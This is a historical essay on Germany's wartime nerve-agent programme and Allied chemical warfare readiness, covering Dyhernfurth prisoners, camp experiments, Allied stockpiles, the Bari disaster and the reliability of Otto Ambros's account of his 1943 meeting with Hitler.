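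Counts from captured depots show that Germany had millions of gas munitions, with tabun as one part of a stockpile that still consisted largely of older gases. At Munster-Ost the Allies found 763,580 gas shells and rockets and 7,000 bombs, weighing some 17,000 tonnes in all. Lübbecke held 530,000 shells and mines in the months after the war, 117,000 of them Italian. St. Georgen in Bavaria held 1,655,000 because the US Army was collecting munitions there from elsewhere. These figures combine every kind of gas, so they do not show exactly how many munitions held tabun, and some shells may have been counted more than once.

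### Prisoners and workers at Dyhernfurth

Prisoners from Gross-Rosen, a concentration camp in Silesia with two subcamps at the plant, did much of the most dangerous work. WW2 Aerial Recon Studies describes how prisoners in the first subcamp filled bombs and shells with tabun. The second, larger subcamp opened in 1943 to support the plant's expansion. The usual estimate is about 3,000 prisoners.

Schmaltz has no doubt that the prisoners worked with inadequate protection and suffered severe damage to their health. One survivor, Tadeusz Karol, testified that he had to enter the filling station without protective equipment to check whether tabun had contaminated it. He collapsed, and an injection of atropine saved his life. But according to the Science History Institute, the Germans often refused to treat prisoners who had received lethal doses.

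German employees died in accidents too. Ambros told the court that he had been very anxious about a disaster, and that in 1943 or 1944 he had suggested using IG Farben's share of Anorgana's profits for an employees' fund. He did not mention the prisoners in this part of his testimony.

There is no reliable death toll. Popular accounts usually cite more than 300 accidents and at least ten deaths, figures that go back to *A Higher Form of Killing*, a 1982 history by Robert Harris and Jeremy Paxman. Ten is almost certainly far too low for prisoner deaths, since Ouvry writes that many prisoners died from the poison, disease or malnutrition. It is probably closer to the number of fatal accidents that the managers admitted to. The SS had no interest in keeping an accurate list of accidents, and even an accurate list would leave out deaths from hunger or overwork.

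Schmaltz found no confirmation in the available sources for the further claim that German scientists used Dyhernfurth prisoners as test subjects for nerve agents. Witnesses confirm that staff gave atropine to people who had been poisoned, but treating accidents is different from running planned tests. So many records are missing that the lack of confirmation falls well short of proving that no such tests took place.

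### Experiments on soldiers and camp prisoners

The army certainly experimented on people elsewhere. Scientists at Spandau and the Military Medical Academy in Berlin tested new war gases on animals, on themselves, and on soldiers, officer cadets and convalescents. The soldiers were officially volunteers and received between 5 and 100 reichsmarks. Schmaltz suspects that group pressure also played a part. Some of the soldiers had health problems for years afterwards. The German interior ministry's 1931 guidelines forbade experiments without consent, but there is no sign that the military researchers ever discussed them.

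IG Farben's own nerve agent research apparently involved only animal tests and chemists' experiments on themselves. The writer Ernst Klee claimed that the Spandau laboratory also experimented on condemned prisoners from Plötzensee in Berlin, but his only evidence was one witness who had heard about it from others.

The evidence of experiments in the concentration camps is much stronger, and those experiments were far worse. Every series of experiments that Schmaltz reconstructs involved older gases, with no documented use of tabun or sarin. Most were attempts to find treatments or protection for German troops.

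SS doctors began testing remedies for mustard gas on prisoners at Sachsenhausen, near Berlin, in October 1939. A month earlier, retreating Polish troops had blown up a bridge at Jasło with mustard gas mines, apparently by mistake, and injured 14 German soldiers, two of them fatally. The doctors put mustard gas on the arms of 23 prisoners. In a second series of tests, on eight prisoners, they deliberately infected some of the wounds with bacteria. The remedies did not work.

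At about the same time, two army pharmacologists, Ludwig Lendle and Wolfgang Wirth, tested one of these remedies on 23 officer cadets. Their report mentions a technique that had been used on "the cases treated at Sachsenhausen", so they clearly knew about the SS experiments. In 1947 Wirth denied any knowledge of camp experiments, but he admitted in 1951, when a prosecutor was investigating one of the SS doctors, that he had visited Sachsenhausen and seen the victims. This is good evidence that the army's research was not entirely separate from the crimes of the SS.

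At Natzweiler in Alsace, the anatomist August Hirt began mustard gas experiments on prisoners in November 1942. Three of the men who died that December were Karl Kirn, Friedrich Karl Tries and Wilhelm Müssgen. Otto Bickenbach, a professor at the German university in Strasbourg, then used a gas chamber at the camp to test whether a common drug protected people against phosgene. In the summer of 1944 he exposed 40 prisoners in groups of four, raising the dose of gas and lowering the dose of the drug from one test to the next.

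Four German Sinti died after the last test: Zirko Rebstock, Adalbert Eckstein, Andreas Hodosy and Josef Reinhardt. A former prisoner described an earlier series of tests in 1943 with 50 to 60 deaths, but his statements were inconsistent and historians still disagree about whether that series took place. Wirth visited Bickenbach's assistant and advised him on the instruments for measuring the gas, although it is uncertain how much Wirth knew about their purpose.

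The last experiments began at Neuengamme, near Hamburg, in December 1944. Scientists made about 150 prisoners drink water that they had poisoned with lewisite, a blistering agent containing arsenic, and then tried to purify. Tests with nitrogen mustard followed in January. The scientists then proposed giving eight prisoners doses that might kill them, to establish what amount was harmful. Himmler, the head of the SS, refused permission on 16 February 1945, citing "the current situation". As far as Schmaltz knows, Himmler had never before refused an experiment on camp prisoners.

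### Secrecy and the missing records

Germany disguised the programme in several ways. Montan carried state-owned gas factories on its books so that they did not look like government property. The contract for the Ammendorf mustard factory, signed in 1935, required the companies to deal with outsiders in their own names while acting for the war ministry. Tabun had the code names T 83 and Gelan, and sarin was T 46. The pilot plant at Heidkrug looked like a farm, and official names used the word "smoke" in place of "gas".

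None of this could hide a large industrial site from the people who worked there, but a worker who knew the product was deadly did not necessarily know its chemistry or its role in German war plans. Splitting the programme among companies, laboratories and depots probably limited what any one person could reveal.

From the autumn of 1944 the army and the companies systematically destroyed their records on gas. Officials had given the most sensitive orders only orally, especially those for experiments in the camps. Some papers survived because they had left their original offices. The Spandau laboratory had moved staff and documents to Munster to escape the bombing and the Soviet advance, and the British found them there.

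The losses affect some questions much more than others. Production figures passed through several ministries and companies, so historians can compare copies that different offices kept. To explain the delays at Dyhernfurth, they rely more on what the managers, many of them in custody and facing possible trial, told Allied interrogators. They know about the deaths among the prisoners mainly from survivors' testimony and whatever the people responsible chose to write down.

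## Allied gas stocks and how ready they were for use

The United States made nearly twice as much war gas as Germany during the Second World War, almost all of it types that chemists knew in 1918. Most of this gas never left the country. The Allies had publicly threatened to retaliate if Germany or Japan used gas, so it mattered how much gas they had within reach of enemy targets on a given day, and whether their troops could deliver it and withstand any gas attack in return.

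### American production and the figure of 146,000 tons

According to Smart's *History of Chemical and Biological Warfare*, American factories produced about 146,000 tons of war gas between 1940 and 1945. Mustard gas made up more than 60 percent of it.

| Gas | Tons | Main plants |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | Over 87,000 | Edgewood (Maryland), Huntsville (Alabama), Pine Bluff (Arkansas), Rocky Mountain (Colorado) |
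| Distilled mustard, a purer form | Over 4,600 | Edgewood from 1944, Rocky Mountain from 1945 |
| Phosgene | About 20,000 | Edgewood, Huntsville, Duck River (Tennessee) |
| Lewisite | About 20,000 | Huntsville, Pine Bluff, Rocky Mountain, until 1943 |
| Cyanogen chloride | About 12,500 | Warners (New York), Azusa (California) |
| Hydrogen cyanide | About 560 | Du Pont and American Cyanamid |
| Nitrogen mustard | About 100 | Pine Bluff |

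(The two cyanide compounds work by stopping the body's cells from using oxygen.)

The United States had started from very little. In 1937 Edgewood restarted its First World War mustard plant and made 154 tons, according to the Department of War's *History of United States' Involvement in Chemical Warfare*. The other three arsenals were new, and large-scale production was only beginning in 1942.

The United States produced about 146,000 tons of gas, though some accounts mistakenly give this as the amount it shipped overseas. Smart's production figures for the individual gases add up to about 144,800 tons, and rounding probably explains the difference. The Department of War also gives 146,000 tons as the output of plants within the United States.

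The amount overseas was much smaller. Kleber and Birdsell (1966), in *The Chemical Warfare Service*, the US Army's official history of the service's work abroad, call it "token quantities". Their figures allow a rough estimate for Europe, where the American stock was largest. In April 1945 it included about 16,800 long tons of gas in bombs, 8,200 in bulk containers, and roughly 2,500 in artillery and mortar shells, for a total of about 27,500 long tons, or nearly 31,000 short tons, the usual American unit. So about a fifth of wartime production was in Europe at the end, and the Pacific stocks were far smaller.

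By weight, this "token" stock was more than twice Germany's entire wartime output of tabun. Kleber and Birdsell were comparing it with the amount a gas war would have used. Mustard gas works by covering ground, which takes large quantities. Early in the build-up, American air planners in Britain estimated that they would need 34,000 tons of persistent gas in bulk, in addition to filled bombs.

### British and Soviet stocks

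Britain was already making mustard gas when the United States entered the war, largely at plants that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) ran for the government, including Randle near Runcorn and the Valley Works at Rhydymwyn in north Wales. Commonly quoted figures for Britain's total wartime output are about 40,000 tons of mustard gas and 14,000 tons of phosgene and other lung irritants. The stock at any one time is harder to establish.

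By the beginning of 1943 British gas production had almost stopped because there were too few containers. The best ones required corrosion-resistant steel, and other military users had a stronger claim on it. The British tried concrete tanks, but the gas seeped through. ICI's scientists then found a way to line the tanks with lead. The company agreed to build six lined tanks for the US Eighth Air Force, each holding 500 tons, at Barnham in Suffolk and Melchbourne Park in Northamptonshire.

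Kleber and Birdsell describe Britain as keeping only a "small retaliatory capacity" alongside the American one, which probably fits 1945 better than 1942. By their own account, American forces in Europe in 1942 and 1943 depended on British stocks for nearly all their ability to retaliate. Britain agreed to supply them with about 6,500 phosgene bombs, a small reserve of bulk gas, and spray containers that an aircraft could drop.

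Soviet figures are the least certain. Work that Russian researchers published after the Soviet collapse suggests a wartime output of more than 100,000 tons, mostly mustard gas and lewisite, with major plants at Chapayevsk and Dzerzhinsk in the Volga region. If this is roughly right, the Soviet Union also made considerably more gas than Germany. But we can't tell from a production total how much gas was in usable shells and bombs, or how much was lost in the retreats of 1941 and 1942.

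### The threats of 1942 and 1943

Churchill made the best-known British threat in a broadcast on 10 May 1942. He said Britain would treat an unprovoked German gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself, and would use its air power to spread gas over military targets in Germany "on the largest possible scale". The British government repeated the warning in April 1943.

Roosevelt gave his first warning on 5 June 1942, telling Japan that if it kept using gas against China or any other Allied country, the United States would respond with "retaliation in kind and in full measure". On 8 June 1943 he extended the threat to all the Axis powers. That statement ruled out American first use but promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" against munitions centres, ports and other military targets throughout the attacker's territory.

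Churchill and Roosevelt both promised more than the Geneva Protocol's reservations required. Britain had reserved a right to retaliate, and Churchill committed it to retaliating on behalf of an ally. Roosevelt made much the same commitment for China, although the United States was not a party to the treaty.

Kleber and Birdsell conclude that the United States could not have retaliated swiftly at the time of Roosevelt's 1942 statement. Supplies in the Pacific support their conclusion. Hawaii had about 500 tons of gas. Australia was waiting for its first 870 tons of mustard gas, which left the United States in April and did not arrive until August. The machinery for filling bombs reached Australia in July without drawings or assembly instructions, so chemical officers put it together by guesswork. They had 14,000 empty bombs to fill only because the ships carrying them could not reach the Philippines.

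Roosevelt's 1943 threat of swift retaliation was also premature, at least for American forces. About 31,000 mustard bombs reached American depots in Britain between April and July of that year, and by December the stock of these bombs was 205,485. According to Kleber and Birdsell, the air forces in Europe reached the minimum supply for retaliation at the beginning of 1944, about six months after the threat.

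Britain was better able to carry out Churchill's threat, because it already had gas, bombers and airfields within range of Germany. It is much less clear how long it could have kept up a campaign "on the largest possible scale" in 1942, because production soon stalled for lack of containers.

### Organisation, training, intelligence and plans

Kleber and Birdsell assess American readiness by five things that chemical officers believed it depended on: organisation, training, intelligence, planning and supply. No gas war tested these judgments, and the evidence for several of them comes from the same officers whose work they describe. Even so, Kleber and Birdsell are fairly critical of American readiness.

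Organisation for gas warfare was only partly adequate. The chief American chemical officer in Europe advised the American theatre commander but had no post in the supreme Allied headquarters, where Eisenhower and his staff made the main strategic decisions. In the Southwest Pacific, the chief chemical officer had too few staff and only informal links with the Allies, the US Navy and even the Army's own air forces. His counterpart in the Central Pacific was better placed because he coordinated chemical planning for all the services there, but he also had too few staff officers.

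Kleber and Birdsell thought gas warfare would have caused a "wild scramble" to find and train gas officers for individual units. The Army would also have needed more chemical mortar battalions and service units. In their view, it could have converted other units to these roles in days or weeks if gas warfare got high priority and the equipment was available. But those units already had other work, and the start of gas warfare would probably have intensified the rest of the fighting.

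Training was in better shape. Nearly every soldier had received some instruction, and schools in each theatre could have expanded quickly. The instruction was sometimes makeshift. Smart recounts that in the 1941 manoeuvres the Army used signs reading "Mustard Gas" to mark some areas as contaminated, and elsewhere simulated the gas with a molasses product that was hard to get out of uniforms. Kleber and Birdsell thought that most soldiers trained at these schools could have managed without a refresher course. They cite a senior officer's view that soldiers learn fast and remember well when their lives depend on it, which may be true but is a poor substitute for practice.

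Intelligence was the weakest of the five. Technical teams did good work on captured masks and other equipment, which suggested that German and Japanese troops were well prepared to defend themselves against gas. But the Army had no direct evidence of whether either enemy meant to use gas, and it did not identify the German nerve agents until the war was ending.

The first theatre plans for gas warfare, which the War Department demanded in December 1942, were poor because there was too little gas and too little experience. Over the next two years they became detailed, and some of those for the Pacific named specific target areas. Kleber and Birdsell think they were probably realistic, but the plans almost never reached the chemical officers in the field who would have had to carry them out, so nobody knows whether those officers would have agreed.

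### Masks and protective clothing

In supplies, the Americans were much better prepared to survive a gas attack than to sustain one. The Army bought more than 8.4 million M2-series masks and over 13 million lighter M3s. For the invasion of Normandy it also had a newer assault mask, the M5, with the filter attached directly to the facepiece, and it bought more than 500,000 of these in all. Kleber and Birdsell consider the supply of masks ample in every theatre after the first year of the war, and the supply of protective clothing reasonable by late 1943.

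Civilians received masks too. Britain had distributed about 38 million by the outbreak of war. In Hawaii the authorities eventually issued 425,699, and local workers made nearly 38,000 "bunny" hoods for children because no masks were small enough for them.

Troops who had the equipment could not always use it. In the Southwest Pacific, the standard mask weighed five pounds and was almost unbearable in the heat, and moisture threatened its filters. The theatre ordered lighter training masks, but soldiers could not replace the paper seals once they tore them off, so officers in Australia had a Sydney paper manufacturer make a reusable seal based on a milk bottle cap.

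Clothing was an even bigger problem. Full protection against mustard gas required treated long underwear beneath treated outer garments, with gloves, leggings and a hood. According to a 1943 survey, combat troops in New Guinea wore no underwear. The policy of April 1944 provided full protection for only 15 percent of soldiers in the theatre and a lighter version for another 35 percent. The remaining half, who served in rear areas, got no protective clothing.

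Decontamination equipment was also somewhat short, partly because the Army used it for other things. Its truck-mounted sprayers were used to give pilots showers in Italy and to supply all of Naples's water for ten days after the Allies took the city. General William Porter, who headed the Chemical Warfare Service, thought the official requirement for decontamination was unrealistically high, since troops would have gone around heavily contaminated ground. His argument was reasonable for an army with room to manoeuvre, but less so for one that had to hold a beach or a port.

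### Gas within reach of the enemy

Kleber and Birdsell consider supply probably the most important of the five. The table combines their stock figures with their estimates of how much use the gas in each theatre could have supported.

| Theatre | Stock of 100-pound gas bombs | What the theatre's gas could have supported |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 205,485 in December 1943 | 14 operational days of air attack |
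| Italy | Not stated | Bands of gas most of the way across the peninsula, early in 1944 |
| Southwest Pacific | 22,400 in March 1943 | Four or five days |
| Central Pacific | 15,244 in July 1944 | One attack on an area the size of Iwo Jima |

The Iwo Jima comparison slightly overstates what the stock could do. The island covers about seven and a half square miles, and by the Army's standard tables the Central Pacific's mustard bombs would have contaminated only four and a half. Kleber and Birdsell count this as enough for one attack because the vapour would have spread and the bombs would not have needed to hit the whole island. Most chemical officers believed that a single attack would have ended Japanese resistance there. It would also have used up the theatre's mustard bombs, leaving none for the next island.

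By the same tables, the 306,963 bombs of this size in Europe in April 1945 would have contaminated about 90 square miles once at that density, which is a large area for a single battle but a very small part of Germany.

In the Southwest Pacific, even the available gas was hard to use. The March 1943 plan relied on one depot in Queensland for an immediate strike. Within seven hours, crews could have filled and delivered enough spray tanks for a mission by 16 aircraft, and other stocks would have supported 63 more flights by single aircraft. After that the theatre would have run out of tanks, because pilots normally dropped them after spraying. Australia also had more than 160,000 gas shells, but the planners could not say how long it would take to move them to the front. During the Papua campaign, which had just ended, the Army had sent forward only one American artillery piece.

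Many of the bombs leaked, and the mustard gas in some of them deteriorated. Copthorne, the theatre's chief chemical officer, wanted to keep the bombs close to the fighting, but he rarely got the ships to move them. When the Army opened a gas depot in the Philippines near the end of the war, inspectors found that few of the bombs still in Australia and New Guinea were fit to use. By then the theatre's plans relied on a reserve on the American west coast. The bombs in England lasted much better, and inspectors there found only about one percent leaking.

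### What fourteen days meant

The figure for Europe was a planning estimate in operational days, meaning days on which the air forces carried out gas attacks. It counted the filled bombs and much of the bulk gas that chemical units could load into empty bombs. Planners at the American 12th Army Group put the total at 21 days, so the estimate depended a good deal on how heavily planners assumed the air forces would attack.

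In May 1944, shortly before the invasion of Normandy, air planners estimated that it would take 45 days to bring a new stock of mustard bombs from the United States. If Germany had begun using gas on 1 June and the Americans had ordered more bombs the same day, daily attacks would have used up their existing stock in fourteen days, and they would have had to wait until mid-July for more. Kleber and Birdsell allow that bad weather and pauses might have spread those fourteen days of attacks over four weeks, but that would still have left a gap of about 17 days. To avoid any gap, the air forces would have had to attack at less than a third of the planned rate from the start.

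Kleber and Birdsell's answer is high-priority air transport, but the quantities make this doubtful. If the fourteen days refer to the stock of December 1943, the air forces would have dropped nearly 14,700 of the 100-pound bombs a day, weighing more than 700 tons. A large transport aircraft of the time could carry only several tons across the Atlantic, so matching that rate would have taken roughly a hundred or more arrivals a day. The stock of April 1945 included many much heavier bombs and would have been even harder to replace at the same pace. By comparison, when mortar fuzes failed on Okinawa in 1945, the Army met eleven emergency requests by air, delivering about 23 tons in total.

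Porter and his colleague General Alden Waitt were more confident. They told the Army's historians in 1961 that gas would have received the necessary priority. They planned to use aircraft and fast ships to bring supplies from the large reserve in the United States while factories made more. They also calculated that the enemy could not start gas warfare on every front at once. The supply plan is plausible for a small Pacific island, where a few planeloads might have mattered. In Europe, aircraft could probably have brought urgent items such as fuzes, but most of the bombs would have had to come by sea.

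So "fourteen days" meant the Americans could have retaliated heavily for a few weeks, but would then have had to cut back sharply or rely on the British until the ships arrived. But they were ready for the first strikes. Before the Normandy landings, commanders sent gas bombs to the airfields so that aircraft could retaliate within 24 hours.

### The disaster at Bari

Commanders could shorten the wait by moving gas close to the front before anyone needed it. They did this in Italy in 1943 because Allied intelligence feared that Germany would use gas against the landings on the mainland. Kleber and Birdsell judged that the stocks arrived "too soon".

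The American cargo ship *John Harvey* loaded 2,000 mustard bombs at Baltimore and sailed via Algeria and Sicily to Bari, on Italy's Adriatic coast, arriving on 28 November (Military Health System, *Mustard Disaster at Bari*, 2015). The port was supplying the British Eighth Army and a new American air force, and every inner berth was full or unready. Few people there knew what the ship carried, so it got no priority for unloading and was still waiting at a crowded jetty four days later.

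On the evening of 2 December German bombers attacked the brightly lit harbour and sank 17 ships. No bomb hit the *John Harvey*, but burning debris from another ship set it on fire and it blew up, killing everyone on board. Some of the mustard gas went up with the smoke, and some dissolved in the oil covering the water, where survivors were swimming. An offshore breeze carried most of the airborne gas out to sea, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Naval Armed Guard at Bari Italy*.

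Hospital staff did not know that their patients had been exposed to gas, so they left them in oily clothes that kept the mustard against their skin for hours. The patients developed burns, blisters and temporary blindness, but doctors began to suspect a chemical only when patients started dying. Lieutenant Colonel Stewart Alexander, an American medical officer, eventually confirmed that it was mustard gas.

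The most widely used count is 628 gas casualties among military and merchant seamen, out of more than 800 people in hospital after the raid. Within two weeks, 69 of the 628 had died, or about 11 percent. That rate is very high for a gas that usually injures far more people than it kills, and the likely reasons are the oil and the delay in treatment. *Chemical Disaster at Bari, Italy, 1943*, on the popular history site WW2 Days, puts the deaths at over 80 American servicemen by the end of the year, but this figure probably covers patients of all nationalities and includes later deaths.

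None of these figures covers the people of Bari. The Military Health System conservatively estimates that the raid caused 1,000 civilian casualties, but nobody counted how many of them had been gassed. Many people fled the city, and some may have died elsewhere without treatment. The number of gas deaths was therefore almost certainly higher than the hospital count, but the difference cannot be reliably estimated.

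Accounts also differ on the size of the cargo. An entry in *Derek Law's Bibliography* gives 100 tons of mustard gas, which is what 2,000 100-pound bombs would weigh. According to HistoryNet, each bomb held 60 to 70 pounds of the chemical, so the ship was carrying 60 to 70 tons of gas.

The Allies announced the raid but concealed the gas. Churchill was especially insistent on secrecy because he thought the story would give Germany a propaganda victory. An article on RallyPoint, an online network for American service members, claims that he had mustard gas removed from British medical records and the deaths attributed to "burns due to enemy action". American records did mention the gas. The secrecy seems to have succeeded, since Germany knew nothing about the cargo, according to Ghost Bombers, a specialist website on the air war. It probably also led to more deaths, because people who didn't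 know they had been exposed to mustard gas had no reason to wash it off or see a doctor.

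## What each side knew about the other's gases

In the spring of 1943 the Allies had far more war gas than Germany but did not know that Germany was making a nerve agent, tabun. German experts knew how unusual tabun was but still suspected that the Allies had it too. Their mistaken suspicion may have mattered more than the Allies' ignorance, because Hitler apparently heard it from his leading gas expert when he asked what the enemy had.

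### Rumours of a new gas

On 10 May 1942, the day Churchill threatened Germany with retaliation, the British United Press news agency circulated a report from the German frontier that Germany "almost certainly" had a new chemical weapon. *Gas Warfare*, a New Zealand newspaper item on the report, added that the German army was issuing a longer gas mask with a new filter.

Five weeks later the US War Department passed on a similar rumour to its officers, this time under the right name. Tactical and Technical Trends' *Nerve Gas* (1942), an item in an intelligence bulletin of 18 June, described unconfirmed reports that Germany had used a "Nerve Gas" in Russia. The Chemical Warfare Service said that American chemists knew of no practicable agent with the reported effects, but that it was still investigating because the rumours persisted. Dyhernfurth began producing tabun that month.

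The American chemists had some reason to doubt the rumour. Its most specific claim, that Germany had used a nerve agent in Russia, was false, and false reports of secret weapons are common in any war. But the Americans also judged what German chemists could make by what they themselves knew how to make, which was a much weaker reason for doubt.

Another item in Tactical and Technical Trends, *New Type of German Vesicant Reported*, passed on a report from London that Germany was making a new vesicant, or blister agent, different from both mustard and lewisite. One of the factories appeared to be in Poland. This may have been a garbled report of tabun, but the details fit only loosely. Tabun was made at Dyhernfurth, which was then in German Silesia, and IG Farben also worked on newer blister agents such as nitrogen mustard. If the report did come from Dyhernfurth, the analysts had the location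 roughly right but mistook a nerve agent for a blister agent.

Kleber and Birdsell explain that the US Army entered the war with four basic gases (mustard, phosgene, lewisite and a tear gas) and drew its weapons and tactics largely from the First World War. Officers with this background would probably have mistaken a newly reported German gas for an improved version of one they already had.

The Allies' best clue about German nerve agents probably came from a chemist who had worked at the German army's gas laboratory in Spandau, and whom British forces captured in Tunisia in May 1943. He told his interrogators about a colourless liquid that attacked the nerves and shrank the pupils, which fits tabun and none of the gases in Allied stocks. British specialists seem not to have believed him, or at least did not act on what he said. They may have suspected him of exaggerating or planting a story,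 or British and American intelligence officers may have been too sure that their own chemists were ahead.

### How close Allied chemists came

The Allies were not very far behind. The German chemists Lange and von Krueger had openly described the toxic effects of some phosphorus compounds in 1932, and a British group under Bernard Saunders followed up their work during the war. In 1941 the group made DFP, which blocks the same enzyme as tabun, and in 1942 it made a compound now called fluorotabun. Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues (2025), in *History of Organophosphorus Compounds*, also describe an American programme that began in 1941 and tested about 200 substances as possible war gases. Some of its work was on phosphorus compounds.

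So the Allies were secretly studying the same family of chemicals as tabun and sarin, and knew that some of them were poisonous, but had not found one toxic enough to replace the gases they were already making. DFP is dangerous, but much less so than tabun or sarin. A scientist who had tested it could reasonably have concluded that phosphorus compounds were only moderately interesting and that stories of a gas that killed within minutes were exaggerated. This is a guess, but it would explain why people who had done this research failed to recognise what the prisoner was describing.

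### From Normandy to the captured shells

Allied commanders took some risks because they did not know about tabun. Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor at Canisius College, writes that General Montgomery had his troops leave their anti-gas equipment in England when they sailed for Normandy in June 1944. American soldiers carried masks but had no rubber clothing to keep a liquid agent off their skin.

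General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces in the landings, later wrote that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas "could have forced a decision in one of history's climactic battles". He was relieved that Germany had not used any. Mustard gas alone would have posed this danger, and tabun would have made it worse.

The Allies finally learned about tabun by capturing it. The Red Army overran Dyhernfurth early in 1945, and in April the British found stocks of the gas in Germany. The journalist Rob Evans reports that Britain's chemical warfare centre, Porton Down, was testing it on people within two weeks, before its scientists knew what the compound was or how it harmed the body. If anyone there had taken the earlier reports seriously, the staff should have known roughly what to look for.

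### What the Germans believed about the Allies

German experts had one very good source on Allied gas research. After France fell in 1940, a delegation of 30 to 40 German scientists copied the French gas records in minute detail and questioned staff at the research centre at Le Bouchet. Desmaroux, a French laboratory director, later told Allied investigators that the visitors had seemed worried in 1940 that British aircraft would spray gas on an invasion force. In his view, the Germans remained afraid of gas throughout the occupation, and towards the end they worried most about the Soviet Union, because they considered its forces the best protected.

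French records could not show what Britain and the United States had done since 1940, so German chemists apparently relied partly on what was missing from foreign journals. Dinan, citing the memoirs of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recounts that Ambros noticed that Allied journals had published nothing on phosphorus insecticides since 1939. Ambros took this as a sign that Allied censors were hiding nerve agents. German chemists had stopped publishing on these compounds to hide their own nerve agents, so they knew what such a gap could mean.

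Dinan's own explanation is that the Allies were hiding research on insecticides. Insects spread diseases that could cripple an army, and Allied governments did not want to help Germany control the insects. A postscript to his essay tells a similar story about chemists at Liège in Belgium, who stopped publishing on related compounds in 1939. German observers supposedly assumed the work had become secret, when the chemists had only dropped unpromising research. The postscript has no source, so the Liège story needs independent confirmation.

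Dinan probably makes the German inference look more foolish than it was. Britain and the United States were doing secret weapons research on phosphorus compounds, whatever else their censors had in mind. A German chemist who suspected this was right, but overestimated how far the research had got.

### The conference of 15 May 1943

Ambros gave the most detailed account of how these beliefs reached Hitler, in testimony that appears in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal volumes. He headed the armaments ministry's war gas committee. He said that the ministry summoned him to Berlin by telegram and that he was then flown to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Speer was there with an official named Schieber, representatives of the General Staff and the heads of several industrial committees.

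Gas was the last item on the agenda and took about an hour. Speer and Schieber first discussed the general military situation. Ambros then presented a table that compared the General Staff's requirements for each gas with production and stocks. Hitler was disappointed because Germany had not met even half of the requirement for most types.

Hitler asked, "What is the other side doing?" Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could perhaps make more of the gas than Germany could. Hitler accepted that this was true of countries with petroleum, but said Germany had a special gas, tabun: "In this we have a monopoly in Germany."

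Ambros told him that foreigners probably knew about tabun as well. He said that it had been "publicized as early as 1902" and that both tabun and sarin appeared in patents. If Germany used them, he said, other countries could very soon copy them and make much larger quantities.

When counsel asked whether Hitler had seemed to want to use gas, Ambros answered that Hitler had not, "but around him there were people who did". He named Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organisation, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, and Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann. He said he had never spoken to any of them, so this part of his testimony was hearsay.

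### How later writers changed the story

The conference became well known around 2010, when Dinan argued that Ambros had deliberately misled Hitler. *Did Nazi scientist save Allies from Hitler's deadly gas?* (Walters, 2010) and HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* present his argument for a popular audience. Both are more dramatic than the testimony, and Dinan's essay also differs from the testimony.

| Detail | Ambros's testimony | Later accounts |
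|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 May 1943 | Autumn 1943 (Dinan) |
| Subject | Supply of gas, as the last item on a longer agenda | Whether to use gas against the advancing Soviet army (International Churchill Society) |
| Cause of Hitler's disappointment | German stocks were too small | The Allies might be able to retaliate with nerve agents (Walters) |
| What followed | The army's proposal to expand tabun production | Hitler left abruptly, "and that was the end of it" (HistoryNet) |

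These differences affect the argument, because in the later accounts Hitler is about to decide whether to use tabun and one chemist's answer stops him, while in the testimony he is reviewing supplies and asks a sensible question about the enemy. The conference also considered making more tabun, which would be odd if Hitler had just concluded it was useless.

Walters also writes that Germany had made 12,500 tons of tabun by mid-1943, which is close to its output for the whole war. At its average rate, the Dyhernfurth plant would have made fewer than 5,000 tonnes by the time of the conference, so although only Germany had tabun, its stock was not yet very large.

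### Whether Ambros is a reliable witness

Ambros told this story while on trial on charges that included preparing a war of aggression, and it helped him to appear as the expert who had talked Hitler out of gas warfare. The meeting probably took place, though Walters raises the possibility that it didn't. Ambros gave a date and named senior people he said attended, including Speer, and other evidence shows that German officials were making major decisions about nerve agent production that month. It seems much more likely that he embellished what he said there than that he invented the meeting.

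Two apparent confirmations of his account add little to it. An opinion in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal volumes states that Ambros "may be credited with having participated in dissuading Hitler" from using gas. This is probably from a separate opinion by one judge, Paul Hebert, and not from the main judgment. The only evidence it gives for the claim is what Ambros had told the court. It also states that nobody was known to have used poison gas in the Second World War, although Japan had used it in China.

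The other source is Speer's memoirs, published in 1969. HistoryNet cites them for the conference, but the exchange it quotes matches the English transcript of Ambros's testimony almost word for word, and the tribunal had published that transcript years before the memoirs. The quoted exchange therefore can't count as a second witness's memory of what Hitler and Ambros said. The argument about foreign journals does not appear in Ambros's account of the conference, so the evidence for it is Speer's memoirs as Dinan reports them.

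Speer had his own reasons to stress his opposition to gas. He presented himself as an opponent of gas warfare at his trial in 1946, and he spent much of his later life trying to show that he had been a comparatively decent member of Hitler's government. Because both men benefited from the same story, their accounts are weaker evidence than those of two independent witnesses would be.

### Was tabun known by 1902?

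Some of what Ambros told Hitler was certainly right, since the United States made nearly three times as much mustard gas as Germany during the war. His prediction that other countries could copy the nerve agents was also reasonable, because a Soviet chemist, Kabachnik, made sarin in 1944, apparently without German help. Nobody tested his further claim that they could do so very soon and on a larger scale. Germany had needed years to get from a laboratory sample of tabun to a working factory, though a country that captured an unexploded shell would at least have known what it was trying to make.

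Dinan disputes the claim about 1902. He searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun. He told HistoryNet that what Ambros said was "definitely, unequivocally wrong", and Walters writes that Ambros knew it was untrue.

But a very similar compound appears in the scientific record of those years. *Pharmacists Adolf Schall and Ernst Ratzlaff and the synthesis of tabun-like compounds* (Petroianu, 2014) describes how Schall, a doctoral student at Rostock, made a close relative of tabun in 1898. Schall got its structure wrong. His supervisor, August Michaelis, re-examined the compound in 1903, and Boczkowski and colleagues credit Michaelis with the correct structure, which he gave in an article of about 130 pages.

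If Ambros had this work in mind, he got the exact compound wrong and was off by a year on the article's date. He could easily have made those mistakes speaking from memory, either to Hitler or in court nearly five years later. Dinan could also be literally correct that nobody had published anything on tabun itself.

Still, a foreign chemist could have read all 130 pages of the old article without any reason to think the compound could be a weapon. Neither Schall nor Michaelis noticed that it was especially poisonous, and Petroianu dates that discovery to Schrader's work in 1937. So Ambros was roughly right that the chemistry was public, but wrong to treat this as good evidence that the Allies knew about the gas.

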